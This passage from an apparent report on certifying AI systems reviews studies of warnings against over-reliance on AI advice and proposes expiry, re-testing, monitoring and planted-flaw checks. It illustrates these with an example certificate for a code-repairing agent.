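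With the warning, they also felt about as sure that they had been in the right. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02), so the warning may have helped slightly. The warning did not reduce how understood and supported people felt, which may be why the flattery still worked.

#### Warnings that helped a little

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success. In three experiments, people classified imaginary tissue samples by colour with help from an AI system that was always wrong about one kind of sample, which made up a sixth of the total. Later, they classified more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they got that kind wrong.

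| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | None | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | Warning, but no AI to use | 4% | 6% |

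The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment, but it barely reduced them in the third while people were using the AI. Even with the warning, they made about eight times as many errors as people who worked alone. A warning is a poor substitute for a better system or for requiring people to check the output themselves.

Vicente and Matute recommend stating how often an AI system is wrong instead of how often it is right. People told "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those told "80% correct", but the difference was not statistically significant. Following the recommendation takes almost no effort, so it is reasonable even though the evidence is weak.

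Changing the procedure may work better. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on AI less when they had to give their own answer before seeing its advice. A hospital could require this of clinicians who use a certified system, but it would lose some of the time the system saves.

#### "Risk cases"

Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the Nimrod crash, recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short and easy to understand. The new name might counter confirmation bias by prompting engineers to look for what could go wrong.

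No study has tested whether the new name would make engineers more careful. The closest evidence is the comparison of "20% wrong" with "80% correct", which found a difference in the expected direction that could be due to chance. The name alone probably would not have saved the Nimrod, because the people who signed off the work did not read the reports properly. A shorter document might have helped more, if it still described the fire hazard.

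### Keeping a credential up to date

Frequent updates can quickly make a certificate misleading. Suppose a developer updates its model every two weeks and each update has a 5% chance of undoing the safety property that the auditor tested. The chance that the property still holds after n updates is 0.95ⁿ, which is 74% after three months, 51% after six months and 26% after a year.

An expiry date limits how long people can rely on an old result. It is easy to enforce because a buyer can read the date without understanding the test. But if the date is fixed, the developer knows when it will be re-tested and can take more care just around then. The Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance, so plants could have run their filters harder on those days. Unannounced re-tests would avoid this, and an AI auditor should also change the test questions so that the developer can't train the model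 to answer them.

Re-testing after updates addresses the cause of the problem, but auditors can't repeat a three-month review every two weeks. They could run a short automatic test after every update and a full one after major changes, such as a new model or access to new tools. They should compare each version with the one that originally passed, not only with the one before it. Otherwise, ten updates could raise the error rate from 1% to 3% if auditors tolerate a rise of 0.2 percentage points each time.

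A serious incident should also prompt a review of the approval, since it may reveal a danger the original test missed. But a developer that could lose its certificate by reporting an incident has a reason to keep quiet, just as certified firms may have a reason to under-report injuries. A better rule would be to re-test the product after a reported incident and withdraw the certificate if the developer hides one.

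Some problems never cause a reportable incident, so someone also has to monitor the system in ordinary use. Counting the errors in a random sample of outputs is more reliable than relying on users' impressions. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, people's stated trust barely changed when the accuracy of the advice fell from 90% to 75%, and dropped clearly only after accuracy had fallen further. Their stated trust was also a poor guide to their behaviour. According to TRR 318, the research centre that ran the project, people's confidence did not fully return when the advice improved, but their performance with the advice did recover.

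No one has tested whether these rules affect how careful people are. They could even make a buyer less careful if it thinks that constant re-testing makes its own checks unnecessary.

### An example certificate for a coding agent

Imagine an AI agent that repairs faults in companies' software. It writes a change to the code, and a human engineer decides whether to accept it. A certificate that used the remedies above might look like this:

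| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.1, repairing Python and Java code, with an engineer approving every change |
| Result | 30 of 3,000 test changes (1 in 100) introduced a serious security flaw |
| Exclusions | Other languages, medical and industrial equipment, access to passwords or live systems, and any use without human approval |
| Auditor | Assigned at random and paid from a common fund, with a second auditor repeating a fifth of the tests |
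| Expiry | After six months, or when the developer changes the model, its standing instructions or its tools, unless the new version passes a re-test |
| Suspension | At least 18 serious flaws in a random sample of 1,000 customers' changes, or a break-in traced to the agent's code |
| Withdrawal | A failed full re-test, a hidden incident or false information given to the auditor |

The terms for the auditor have the strongest support, because they follow the Gujarat experiment. There is only weak evidence for stating the result as a rate of flaws rather than successes. The exclusions are necessary for honesty, but the studies of warnings suggest that many readers will ignore them. The coding tool should therefore enforce them where it can, for example by displaying "not covered" whenever a customer turns off human approval or installs a different version.

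The limit of 18 flaws allows for bad luck. If the true rate is still 1 in 100, a sample of 1,000 changes will contain ten flaws on average and will reach the limit less than 2% of the time. If the rate has doubled, the sample will reach the limit about 70% of the time. A lower limit would catch more products whose rate has risen, but it would also suspend more sound ones. These figures assume that reviewers find every flaw. They will miss some, so the scheme would have to measure how many.

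#### Checking the engineers

The certificate covers the agent only when engineers review its work, but engineers may approve changes more quickly once the agent is certified. If they catch far fewer flaws than before, more flaws could get through even if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

A company could test how carefully its engineers review an agent's changes by planting known flaws in a few of them and counting how many the engineers catch. The planted flaws would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because engineers might otherwise learn to recognise them. The software would have to remove any flaws the engineers missed before the code went into use. The company could also make the certificate's cover depend on a minimum score, such as 80%. Publishing the scores might lead engineers to take more care, although moral licensing seems to be stronger when people know that others are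 watching.

Researchers could also use planted flaws to test the certificate itself. They could give every team the same agent and randomly show each team the full certificate, only a "certified" badge, or nothing. Comparing the first two groups would show whether listing the scope and exclusions affects how many flaws teams catch. Researchers would need about 290 planted flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% in the share caught, and more if engineers on the same team tend to make the same mistakes.
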